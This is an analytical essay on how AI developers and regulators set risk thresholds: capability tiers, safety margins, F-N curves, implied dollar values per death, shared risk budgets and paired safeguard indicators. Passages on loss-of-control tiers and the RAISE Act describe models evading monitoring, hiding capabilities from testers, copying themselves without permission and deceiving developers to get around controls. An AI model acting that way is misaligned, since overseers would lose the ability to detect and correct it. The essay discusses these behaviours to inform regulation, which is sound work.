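Until April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps only High and Critical. OpenAI dropped the lower two levels because they triggered no action, describing them as "not operationally involved" in its work.

The remaining two levels have different consequences. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says that a model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. OpenAI's full framework applies the development requirement even to models that the company has no plans to release.

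OpenAI went from three thresholds to two, counting the lines between risk levels rather than the levels themselves. It removed the line between Low and Medium and kept the one between Medium and High. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking steps to reduce the danger. The change is smaller than it sounds because the old rating took safeguards into account, so OpenAI could already add safeguards until a model's rating fell to Medium and then release it. Now the model keeps its High label, and the company has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

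Outsiders did learn something from the lower levels, though. With four levels, a reader could see a model move from Low to Medium well before it approached High, and could ask whether Medium was still as harmless as everyone had assumed. With only two thresholds, a model that just misses High gets the same result as one that is nowhere near it.

OpenAI could replace most of this information by publishing test scores, which show changes in more detail than a label does. In its framework, it promises to disclose capability evaluations for major releases, with redactions where necessary. Scores are harder for the public to read, and their meaning changes when a company changes its tests, so a simple chart still has some value, but it doesn't need to be part of how the company decides whether to release a model.

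Google DeepMind did the opposite a year later. It had built its framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains to spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, considers the added levels an improvement but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

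The two companies disagree less than their different numbers of levels suggest. OpenAI's Low and Medium levels triggered no action, whereas a tracked level that leads Google DeepMind to run more evaluations does trigger one.

### What the EU code requires of tiers

Developers that follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) choose how many tiers to have. For each systemic risk, they must define tiers by what models can do, and they may add risk estimates or measures of how a model tends to behave. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. A developer may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the risks that the code specifies.

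A developer whose model hasn't reached any tier can therefore comply by defining just one. If a developer has three tiers for cyberattacks and its new model reaches the third, it has to define a fourth. This requirement keeps developers from running out of thresholds as their models improve.

The code also provides some early warning that doesn't depend on extra tiers. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. They must run lighter tests at trigger points, such as after a set amount of training compute or time. They must also act, for example by restricting access to the model, if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

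Signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for uncertainty from changes in the risk, such as abilities that improve after the assessment; errors in the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do; and safeguards that people switch off or get around.

The code describes the size of the margin only as "appropriate", and the size depends heavily on how a developer combines the three. Suppose a developer allows half an order of magnitude for each of the first two and a whole order for the third. If it treats them as independent errors, the usual statistical method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a margin of about 1.2 orders, or a factor of 17. If it assumes that all three go wrong together, it adds them, which gives a margin of two orders, or a factor of 100. Adding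 them is more suitable where one cause, such as a new way of prompting the model, could both improve its abilities and defeat its safeguards.

Signatories may also express their risk estimates in words, for example in a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. The tiers must be measurable, but a company can compare them with estimates that have all the faults of a coarse grid. The main protection is that, before a model goes on the market, the company must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting its risks, including the margins, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

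### Will a warning tier give enough warning?

A warning tier helps only if a model stays in it long enough for the developer to prepare. Suppose the risk from the invented company's newest models rises tenfold every year, and new safeguards take six months to build. The warning threshold then has to be at least half an order of magnitude below the main one. Adding a margin of one order of magnitude for errors in the risk estimate makes it 1.5 orders below. If the main threshold is two expected deaths a year, the warning threshold is then about 0.06.

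This assumes that risk rises smoothly. If each new model is 100 times riskier than the last, a model could skip the warning tier. Assessing models more often makes the jumps between assessments smaller. Caputo and colleagues propose that developers assign a provisional tier before training starts, based on the planned compute, data and design, then check it at intervals during training and again afterwards. Developers would also reassess a released model when the threat changes, for instance when someone discovers a new way past its safeguards. The provisional tier is particularly useful for security, because a developer has to protect a model's weights from the first day of training.

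OpenAI gets some of the same benefit without a warning tier. It says it will start work on the safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before formally deciding whether the model has crossed it. This is more flexible than a fixed line, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company started on time.

### Crowding below a line

Extra thresholds can reduce the pressure to keep a risk estimate below a single limit. Suppose crossing the two-death threshold would cost the invented company $400 million in lost sales. Four thresholds that each cost $100 million would weaken the temptation to keep the estimate just below any one of them, and would make the response more proportionate to the risk. However, the company would then have four thresholds to dispute.

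A safety margin makes developers crowd at a lower level of risk, which is an improvement, but it doesn't prevent the crowding. A duty such as ALARP helps more inside a tier, because it sets no threshold for developers to stop just below. An auditor could also compare a developer's estimates over several releases. If they keep falling just under a threshold, the auditor should examine the assumptions behind them more closely.

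Developers can also change their thresholds. OpenAI's revised framework no longer covers persuasion. Commenting on the revision, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems were getting close to them. Having more thresholds gives a company more definitions to revise and makes it harder for outsiders to notice when it has weakened one.

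### Top tiers without safeguards

Early tiers tend to have detailed duties because developers already have models near them. The top tier often has few. For each Critical threshold, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum analysis, points out that the responses to Critical were not yet specified.

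There is a reasonable excuse for leaving the safeguards unwritten. Nobody can write good, detailed safeguards for a model nobody has seen, and detailed rules written too early might protect against the wrong thing. A halt is also a strict default, and as long as the company keeps to it, the company itself bears the consequences of not having written them.

The company also decides when the top tier's requirements are complete, and it may do so with a valuable model waiting. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that level for its forthcoming model, Astra. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the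 framework and that its new monitoring carried a computing overhead of about 20%. By 1 September, OpenAI had placed Astra at Critical and published *Path to Astra*, an account of the safeguards that level required. OpenAI was therefore deciding what the top tier required in the same weeks that it was deciding whether a model belonged there, which thresholds are supposed to prevent.

Even if a developer can't choose the safeguards for a tier yet, it can state what they must withstand, who will judge them and how much computing power it will set aside. Signatories of the EU code have to describe the safeguards for every tier in general terms. An instruction only to halt until someone specifies the safeguards barely meets that requirement, if at all.

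In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a series of capability thresholds for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

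Developers can calculate perplexity far more precisely than they can estimate expected deaths, so they could place models correctly even in narrow tiers if everyone used the same test text. But perplexity, like training compute, is only a proxy for danger, so a developer might know its model's exact tier without knowing whether the safeguards for that tier were strong enough.

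## Should deaths, economic losses and other harms have separate thresholds?

So far, the invented company has counted only deaths. But its model is also good at writing code, and criminals could use it to break into banks. Suppose its analysts now estimate $15 million a year in expected losses from cyberattacks, on top of 1.9 expected deaths. The company needs a rule that covers both kinds of harm.

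A regulator could convert every harm to a common scale, for example by counting each expected death as $10 million, and set one limit on the total. It could instead give each harm its own limit and consequence. For example, it could keep a model off the market if expected deaths were too high, but require the company to buy insurance if expected economic losses were too high. Or it could set several limits and apply the same consequence if the model exceeded any of them.

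| Limit per year | Model with 1.9 deaths and $15 million in losses | Model with 3 deaths and no losses |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million on the common scale | Over (total $34 million) | Over (total $30 million) |
| $40 million on the common scale | Under | Under |
| Either 2 deaths or $20 million in losses | Under both | Over the limit on deaths |

A single limit on the common scale cannot give the same results as the either-or limit. A common limit of $20 million stops some models that pass both separate limits. Raising it to $40 million lets those models pass, but also allows a model that is expected to cause up to four deaths a year and no financial losses.

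### The case for a common scale

A common unit makes it easier to spend safety money where it does the most good. Suppose the company can afford only one of two filters. The first prevents 0.05 expected deaths a year, worth $0.5 million, and the second prevents $4 million in expected losses from cyberattacks. On a common scale, the second is the better buy. Koessler and colleagues, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, count consistency across risks as an advantage of risk thresholds, because a developer can set them at the same level for cyber and biological risks. They also point out that a developer can get the same benefit without a common threshold by estimating its risks in the same units.

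The main objection to a common limit is that it lets a developer offset more deaths with lower financial losses, even though only the financial losses can be repaid. If the invented company had a common limit of $40 million and eliminated its $15 million in cyber losses, the limit would allow another 1.5 expected deaths a year.

Safety regulators have been wary of this trade-off too. The US Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), written by Ehrhart and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, rejects cost-benefit criteria for trains that carry natural gas. It notes that many regulators prefer to limit risks to life directly, and that under cost-benefit criteria a change in the economy could make an approved activity unacceptable.

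These objections apply to using a common scale for the upper limit. When a model is below a separate limit on deaths, its developer can still use a common scale to choose between safeguards, as in the ALARP calculation.

### What existing definitions say a death is worth

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures and counts only harm from a single incident. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal alert, the amendments aligned some key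 definitions with California's.

The size of the harm is only part of New York's test. The harm must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. If a hospital's AI system miscalculated doses and killed 60 patients, the death toll would be high enough, but the accident probably wouldn't fit any of these descriptions. The law also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model.

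New York requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and it allows several tiers. It doesn't ban models that pose such a risk, so the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion determine which harms a company has to plan for. The law requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but doesn't give a probability.

A limit that either deaths or economic losses can trigger implies an exchange rate between them, because it treats the two figures as equally serious. A limit of 50 deaths or $1 billion, for example, equates one death with $20 million.

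| Definition | Deaths | Economic harm | Implied dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier draft of SB 53 | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | "Thousands" | "Hundreds of billions" of dollars | About $100 million |

The figures for the earlier draft come from a bill analysis for the California State Assembly. Legislators later halved the number of deaths without changing the amount of money, which doubled the implied value of a death. They may not have meant to judge what a life is worth, because both limits are round numbers that somebody could have chosen separately.

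US agencies have in recent years valued a statistical life at somewhat more than $10 million. The earlier draft's thresholds implied a value close to that, while the final laws give deaths more weight relative to money. At $10 million per life, 51 deaths are equivalent to $510 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would treat a cyberattack that destroyed $900 million of property as worse than an attack that killed 51 people. But only the second attack would exceed the laws' thresholds. This extra weight is defensible because the value of a statistical life is based on small reductions in risk for many people, and a society may reasonably care more about 50 people dying at once.

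OpenAI's figure is much less exact. Dividing $100 billion by 1,000 deaths gives a rate of $100 million per death, but the wording would also fit rates from roughly $10 million to $1 billion. OpenAI also counts "economic damage", which is broader than "property damage" because it would include sales that businesses lose during a power cut.

OpenAI now uses both definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with the law, refers to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses. It acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. An attack that killed 500 people would be severe under the newer document but fall short of the "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework.

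### Harms that fall between the limits

A cyberattack on a power grid that killed 40 people, caused no serious injuries and did $900 million in property damage would pass neither limit in the state laws. Yet at the laws' own rate of $20 million per death, the combined harm would be $1.7 billion. An attack with exactly 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage would also fall short, because the laws require more than those amounts, although its combined harm would be twice either limit.

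Legislators could close this gap by measuring each harm as a percentage of its limit and applying the rule whenever the percentages add up to more than 100%. The attack on the grid would be covered, since it reaches 80% of the limit on deaths and 90% of the limit on damage, for a total of 170%. So would everything that the either-or limit already covers. The rule would in effect treat one death as equal to $20 million in damage, but the law wouldn't have to state that figure.

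The gap matters little when the limits only determine what a developer has to plan for, since the safeguards against an attack that kills 40 people are mostly the same as those against one that kills 60. It matters more when the limits determine what happens after an attack. In New York, developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk within 72 hours. The attack on the grid wouldn't count as such harm, though developers would still have to report it if, for example, someone had caused the deaths by stealing the model's weights.

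The state laws count a serious injury the same as a death, so a gas release that killed five people and seriously injured 60 would pass the limit of 50. If each serious injury counted as a tenth of a death, the total would be 11, well below the limit. Equal counting is simpler and more cautious, but it treats 51 broken legs as equivalent to 51 deaths if a broken leg counts as serious. The RAISE Act's list of definitions doesn't include "serious injury".

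Weighting injuries would require better data. The Federal Railroad Administration notes that there is often less information on injuries than on deaths, because injuries vary widely. A simple compromise would be to count only permanent or life-threatening injuries and give each the same weight as a death.

When measuring economic losses, New York counts intangible property but excludes losses in the value of shares. If a cyberattack destroyed $200 million of data and reduced the victim's market value by $5 billion, only the $200 million would count. The exclusion is reasonable because a fall in share price partly reflects losses that the law has already counted, and the price may recover within a week. But it also leaves out some real losses, such as the business lost when customers permanently leave a company whose security has failed.

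Many small harms can make it unclear whether a limit has been passed. Suppose criminals use a model to steal $10,000 from each of 200,000 people. Whether the $2 billion total passes the limit depends on whether a court treats the thefts as one incident or as 200,000. The same problem arises if a model gives bad medical advice that leads to 500 separate deaths over a year.

The Preparedness Framework also tends to leave out slow harms. OpenAI includes a harm among the risks it tracks most closely only if it would be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. A fraud that drains accounts gradually, and that banks can refund, might meet neither condition.

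A yearly limit would cover these cases. A legislature could add up all harm from the same model and the same kind of misuse, and require action once the total passes a set amount. The Federal Railroad Administration similarly recommends using the total risk for a whole train route, because dividing it by the route's length makes a long route look safer than a short one with the same expected number of deaths. For the same reason, an AI developer shouldn't rely on the risk per conversation when its model has a billion conversations a day.

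### Protecting each person, and preventing disasters

Safety regulators often set two separate limits on the risk of death. One caps the chance that any one person will die (individual risk), and the other caps the chance of an accident that kills many people (societal risk). A developer that uses only one can miss serious dangers.

A limit on individual risk alone doesn't cap the total number of deaths, as the earlier example of a 1 in a million risk to everyone on Earth showed. The total also grows with sales. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of causing a death through a technical fault. If the manufacturer sells 1,000 of these cars, the faults will cause about one death every hundred years, but if it sells 10 million, they will cause about 100 deaths a year.

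A limit on total deaths has the opposite weakness, because it can allow a high risk to a few people. Suppose an AI system controls the valves at a chemical plant, and each of the plant's 200 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of being killed by it. That is 0.2 expected deaths a year, a tenth of the invented company's limit. But each neighbour's risk is 1,000 times the limit for individuals that Koessler and colleagues find many regulators use, which is 1 in a million.

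Individual limits can also depend on who bears the risk and whether they chose it. For transporting natural gas by rail, the Federal Railroad Administration recommends stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. It also reports an estimate that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones. On that basis, a developer could allow more risk to adults who choose to use an experimental model than to people who live next to the plant.

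### How an F-N curve works

Regulators usually show societal risk on an F-N curve. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is F, the yearly frequency of events that kill *at least* that many people. Both axes are logarithmic. The regulator draws a downward-sloping limit line, so deadlier events must be rarer, and the operator's whole curve must stay below it.

The Federal Railroad Administration recommends the line F = 0.001/N as its upper limit, where F is the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. This allows events that kill 10 or more people at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, and events that kill 1,000 or more at 1 in a million. Risks below a second line, 100 times lower, are acceptable without further reductions. Risks between the two lines must be made as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

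Suppose a model could enable three kinds of attack. To plot its curve, the developer starts with the deadliest and adds up the frequencies:

| Kind of attack | Frequency per 10 million years | Frequency of attacks at least this deadly | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills 2,000 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Kills 300 | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Kills 20 | 400 | 434 | 500 |

Each attack is under the limit on its own, but the two deadliest together are slightly over it. Because the curve is cumulative, a developer can't get under the limit by splitting one hazard into several smaller ones, as it could with a risk matrix.

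By this standard, the invented company's limit of two expected deaths a year is very lax. It allows a 2 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. For the same number of deaths, the rail limit is 1 in 10 million, which is 2,000 times stricter. The comparison is a little unfair, because the rail limit covers a single route and people all over the world would use the model. Still, a company that proposed a limit this lax should have to explain the difference.

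### How much worse is one large disaster than many small ones?

The slope of the line reflects how strongly a regulator wants to avoid large disasters. With a slope of −1, an event with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer. With a slope of −2, it has to be 100 times rarer.

| Deaths, at least | Highest yearly frequency with slope −1 | Highest yearly frequency with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
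| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |

A slope of −1 is roughly neutral between large and small disasters. If a model's risk follows such a line exactly, events that kill between 10 and 100 people cause the same expected number of deaths a year as events that kill between 1,000 and 10,000. A regulator that considers 1,000 deaths in one disaster worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents needs a steeper line.

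The Federal Railroad Administration notes that the public often reacts more strongly to one crash that kills 10 people than to 10 crashes that kill one each. Large disasters can also do extra damage by overwhelming hospitals or causing a government to collapse. But a steeper threshold line, which is stricter on large disasters, could lead a regulator to demand a safeguard that prevents one expected death in a large disaster over one that prevents five in small accidents, and more people would die. A regulator should therefore count the extra damage directly when it can estimate it, with a steeper line as a cruder substitute when it can't.

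Countries differ greatly in what they allow. Koessler and colleagues report from the survey by Ehrhart and colleagues that the acceptable frequency of an event with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, a factor of 100,000. The strictest and loosest figures come from these limits:

| Authority and activity | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
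| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The highest risk that counts as acceptable in the British case is 1,000 times the Swiss limit above which a risk is unacceptable. Part of this difference may come from what each limit covers, since a limit for a single tunnel should be stricter than one for a country's entire traffic in dangerous goods. An AI regulator that borrows a limit from another industry has to choose among limits that differ by several orders of magnitude, and then decide whether its own applies to one model, one company or all companies combined.

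### Can the line extend to everyone on Earth?

The lines for natural gas extend to about 10,000 deaths. Extending the line with a slope of −1 to all eight billion people would allow a yearly chance of human extinction of about 1 in 8 trillion. With a slope of −2, the allowed chance would be about a billion times smaller.

No current method could show that a model meets even the looser of these limits. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in a million years requires observing about three million years without one. For the looser limit, it would require 24 trillion years.

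A theoretical argument wouldn't help much either, because it might be wrong. Suppose a developer has a proof that its model can't cause extinction, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake. Suppose also that the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in a million if the proof is wrong. The chance of a mistake then adds a risk of 1 in a billion a year, which is 8,000 times the limit.

A regulator can still use the line for events up to a size where estimates are meaningful, perhaps a few hundred thousand deaths. For larger events, it could require developers to block specific routes to disaster, for example by keeping a model away from equipment that can make viruses. Inspectors could then check that developers had done so, which is far easier than checking a probability of 1 in 8 trillion.

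### Harms that resist numbers

Some harms are hard to measure in deaths or dollars. A model that helps a government identify and silence its critics might cause no deaths and even save money. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths, but warn against neglecting discrimination, disinformation and disruption to society, for which developers first need suitable measures.

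Environmental regulators have faced a similar problem. According to land-use guidance described in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, methods for assessing risks to the environment are lacking. Authorities must still consider rare species and protected wetlands, and some use an index to rate how much damage a substance could do. Such an index helps them compare two sites, but not weigh environmental damage against deaths. Environmental harms are therefore a good reason to have separate thresholds, since a common scale would either leave them out or assign them a value that nobody can defend.

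A developer can sometimes measure whether a harm is happening without being able to say how bad it is. Suppose a model screens benefit claims and wrongly rejects 2% of claims from one ethnic group and 6% from another. The developer can set a limit on the gap between those rates without putting a dollar value on discrimination.

For harms that are harder to measure, developers could use the scenarios that Caputo and colleagues propose. The top tier is the full scenario, and the lower tiers are partial versions of it. For interference in elections, the tiers might look like this:

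| Tier | What happens |
|---|---|
| Low | People use the model to run fake accounts, but few voters see them |
| Middle | Millions of voters receive false voting instructions, and officials have to correct them |
| Top | So many people miss the vote that a court orders a new election |

The tiers are easier to apply when they depend on decisions by outsiders, such as the court's order, because the developer can't dispute whether those decisions were made, though it can still dispute whether its model was responsible. Caputo and colleagues also want scenarios to cover failed safeguards and harmful interactions between several systems, as well as misuse.

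A developer that waits for part of a scenario to happen learns which tier applies only after some damage is done. This may be tolerable if the early damage is small and reversible, like a few fake accounts that a platform can delete, but not for loss of control, where a partial version might be a model that has already copied itself to computers its developer can't reach.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore bases its tiers for loss of control on what a model can do in tests. In the middle tier, a model can do complex work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. In the top tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control. Such a model could hide from testers the evidence that it belongs in the top tier. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated models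 as over a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they were, which is sensible here. It calls most of these tiers exploratory and has not yet defined any for harmful manipulation, which includes interference in elections. It believes that monitoring after release may work better for such harms than testing beforehand.

Regulators can also limit warning events instead of the final harm. The Federal Railroad Administration explains that the American target for reactor core damage exists to protect the public from radiation, although it doesn't measure anyone's dose. An AI regulator could similarly limit how often models disable their monitoring or copy themselves without permission. Developers can count these events even if they can't estimate how many deaths one might cause.

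The RAISE Act already takes a step in this direction by requiring developers to report some deception by their models even when nobody has died or lost money. They must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

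## How is an overall limit divided up and turned into capability thresholds?

American rules for rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and the blast wave. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration simplified licensing by replacing these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three dangers together. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler and colleagues, describes the change and points out that the overall limit stayed about the same, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million and the new one is 100 in a million.

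Separate limits have to be stricter than a single combined limit because the risks add up. If the regulator had allowed 100 in a million for each of the three dangers, a launch could have reached a total risk of 300 in a million and still passed.

The merger changed which launches could go ahead. A rocket with a risk of 50 in a million from debris and 10 in a million from each of the other two dangers would have broken the old limit on debris, but its total of 70 in a million is within the common limit. A common limit lets the operator choose where to reduce risk, whereas separate limits stop any one danger from using up the whole allowance.

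A limit can be divided over time in the same way, so 1 in 1,000 a year is about as strict as 1 in 12,000 a month. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit AI companies' yearly planning, but they warn that it could leave out biological weapons, which may take several years to develop. A developer can avoid this gap by counting all the harm that a year's releases are likely to cause, even if it comes later.

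### Sharing a limit among developers

In AI, several companies would have to share one limit. Suppose a government decides that AI models may together add at most a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a disaster that kills 10,000 people. Five developers have models capable enough to contribute. Analysts have identified four scenarios: a virus release, a chemical attack, a cyberattack on hospitals and power supplies, and a model that escapes its developer's control. The government divides the limit equally:

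| What the limit covers | Calculation | Added risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| All developers and scenarios | | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| One developer | Divide by 5 | 2 in 10,000 a year |
| One developer, virus scenario only | Divide by 4 | 5 in 100,000 a year |
| One attempt, if malicious groups make 10 a year | Divide by 10 | 5 in a million |
| One attempt, if the model had no safeguards | Multiply by 100, because safeguards stop 99% of misuse | 5 in 10,000 |

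All these figures are assumptions. For a disaster that kills exactly 10,000 people, each developer's share is two expected deaths a year, the same limit the invented company has used throughout.

An equal split is the simplest but may not be the best. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which comes mainly from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, compares a risk limit to a budget that a developer can spend on different capabilities. A developer that specialises in coding might allocate a yearly risk of 1.4 in 10,000 to cyberattacks and only 0.2 in 10,000 to each of the other three scenarios. The total would still be 2 in 10,000, but the company would have to keep its model much less useful for biology.

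The government would also need to plan for newcomers and unforeseen dangers. If five more developers caught up, every share would halve, and models already on the market might then exceed their limits. Holding back a fifth of the total would reduce each share from 5 to 4 in 100,000 and leave a reserve for both.

The number of attempts is harder to divide. If only ten groups a year try to make such a virus, and they spread evenly across the five developers' models, each developer faces two attempts, and its model can be allowed to raise each attempt's chance of success by 25 in a million. However, attackers have good reason to choose the model with the weakest safeguards, and its developer would then face all ten attempts. A developer can't be sure that its safeguards won't be the weakest, so it should plan for all ten.

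Koessler et al. and Campos et al. would both prefer regulators to set the overall limit. This also affects how the limit is divided, because companies that set their own limits have no reason to make them add up to a particular total. If each of the five developers adopted a limit of 1 in 1,000, the total could reach 5 in 1,000.

### From a risk threshold to a test result

The last row of the table is still a probability, which no test measures directly. Koessler and colleagues describe how to derive a capability threshold from it. The developer first defines the risk threshold, then builds a risk model that traces the path from a capability to a harm, and finally uses the model to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. American nuclear regulators work in a similar way when they use safety goals to judge whether power stations need new general requirements.

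A simple risk model for the virus scenario might have four steps: designing the virus, obtaining the materials, growing the virus and releasing it. If a typical group without AI has a 10% chance of completing each step once it has completed the ones before, its chance of completing all four is 10% × 10% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000. An AI model without safeguards may add 5 in 10,000, so the chance with its help may reach 6 in 10,000.

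How much help that allows depends on how many steps the model helps with:

| Steps the model helps with | Success rate on each of those steps at the limit (10% without AI) |
|---|---|
| Growing the virus only | 60% |
| Obtaining the materials and growing the virus | 24% |
| All four | 16% |

If a model raised success at the growing step from 10% to 16%, and helped as much with the other three steps, it would already have reached the limit. A company that tested only the growing step might see little cause for alarm. One reason to build risk models, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), is that a capability that seems tolerable by itself may not be tolerable in combination with another.

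The company can now test the model by asking volunteers to grow a harmless virus with its help. It can treat the model as over the threshold if 60% of them succeed, or 16% if the model helps with every step. Someone still has to judge how well results from volunteers in a laboratory carry over to terrorists in a rented garage.

Where nobody can rehearse a step, the developer can ask experts. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. The survey could identify, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. The developer could then test models on that task and others like it, and link the results to an estimated change in real-world risk.

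Deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit can also make the threshold less strict. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that ignores the likelihood of harm may restrict a model even when few attackers can get hold of it or existing defences would stop their attacks.

### Pairing capabilities with safeguards

A capability threshold needs a matching requirement for how strong the developer's safeguards must be once a model crosses it. Campos and colleagues therefore pair two kinds of measurement. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable stand-in for the danger, such as a test score. A *key control indicator* is a measurable stand-in for how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attempted misuse they stop. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must also reach a threshold set for it.

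The acceptable risk, the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold depend on one another, so choosing any two determines the third. In the virus example, with an allowance of 5 in 100,000 a year and a model that helps only with growing the virus, the pairs look like this:

| Share of misuse that safeguards stop | Risk the unprotected model may add per attempt | Success rate at the growing step that reaches the limit |
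|---|---|---|
| None | 5 in a million | 10.5% |
| 90% | 5 in 100,000 | 15% |
| 99% | 5 in 10,000 | 60% |
| 99.9% | 5 in 1,000 | None (even certain success would be within the limit) |

The developer can use the table to find either the capability its safeguards allow or the safeguards its model needs. If its safeguards stop 90% of misuse, it may release a model that takes volunteers to 14% but not one that takes them to 40%. If it already has a model at 40%, it needs safeguards that stop between 90% and 99% of misuse. Campos and colleagues think developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so in practice developers will usually have to hold back the capability. If a developer can't reach the required level of control, Campos and colleagues say it should pause development until it can.

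The difference between 99% and 99.9% matters a great deal in this table, and it's hard to measure. To be 95% confident that safeguards stop at least 99% of attempts, a tester would need to see them stop about 300 in a row. For 99.9%, it would take about 3,000. These numbers hold only if the testers are as inventive as the attackers and nobody publishes a reliable way around the safeguards soon after testing.

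Campos and colleagues want control indicators for three kinds of safeguard. Containment measures prevent people from stealing the model and, if it acts on its own, prevent it from escaping. Deployment measures limit what users can do with it. Assurance processes provide positive evidence that a model able to cause great harm won't do so. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no assurance process that offered strong guarantees for language models.

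They also give an example with invented numbers. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, its developer must protect it to "security level 3" to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They admit that current methods can hardly establish such a link. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) excludes Cybench from its list of useful indicators because models now score about 93% on it. A developer that uses a test as its indicator has to replace the test and redo the expert survey when models get close to full marks.

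### Models whose safeguards users can remove

If users can strip out every safeguard from a model with open weights, the first row of the table applies and the model loses the whole hundredfold allowance. The invented company could release a model behind filters even if it raised volunteers' success rate at the growing step from 10% to 59%, but it could publish the weights only if the model raised that rate to less than 10.5%.

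An ordinary study could not detect such a small increase. Researchers would need roughly 58,000 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 10.5%. In practice, the developer of an open model would have to show that the model gives no useful help with that step, or base its case on something other than an experiment with volunteers.

Anterola and colleagues handle the same problem with a multiplier on harm. They set it at 1 for a model that anyone can use through its developer's servers. It falls below 1 if only approved customers have access, and can rise above 1 if the weights are published, because users can then copy the model, retrain it, remove its safety features and build it into automatic hacking tools. If open release also doubled the number of attempts in the virus example from 10 to 20, the allowance per attempt would fall again, to 2.5 in a million.

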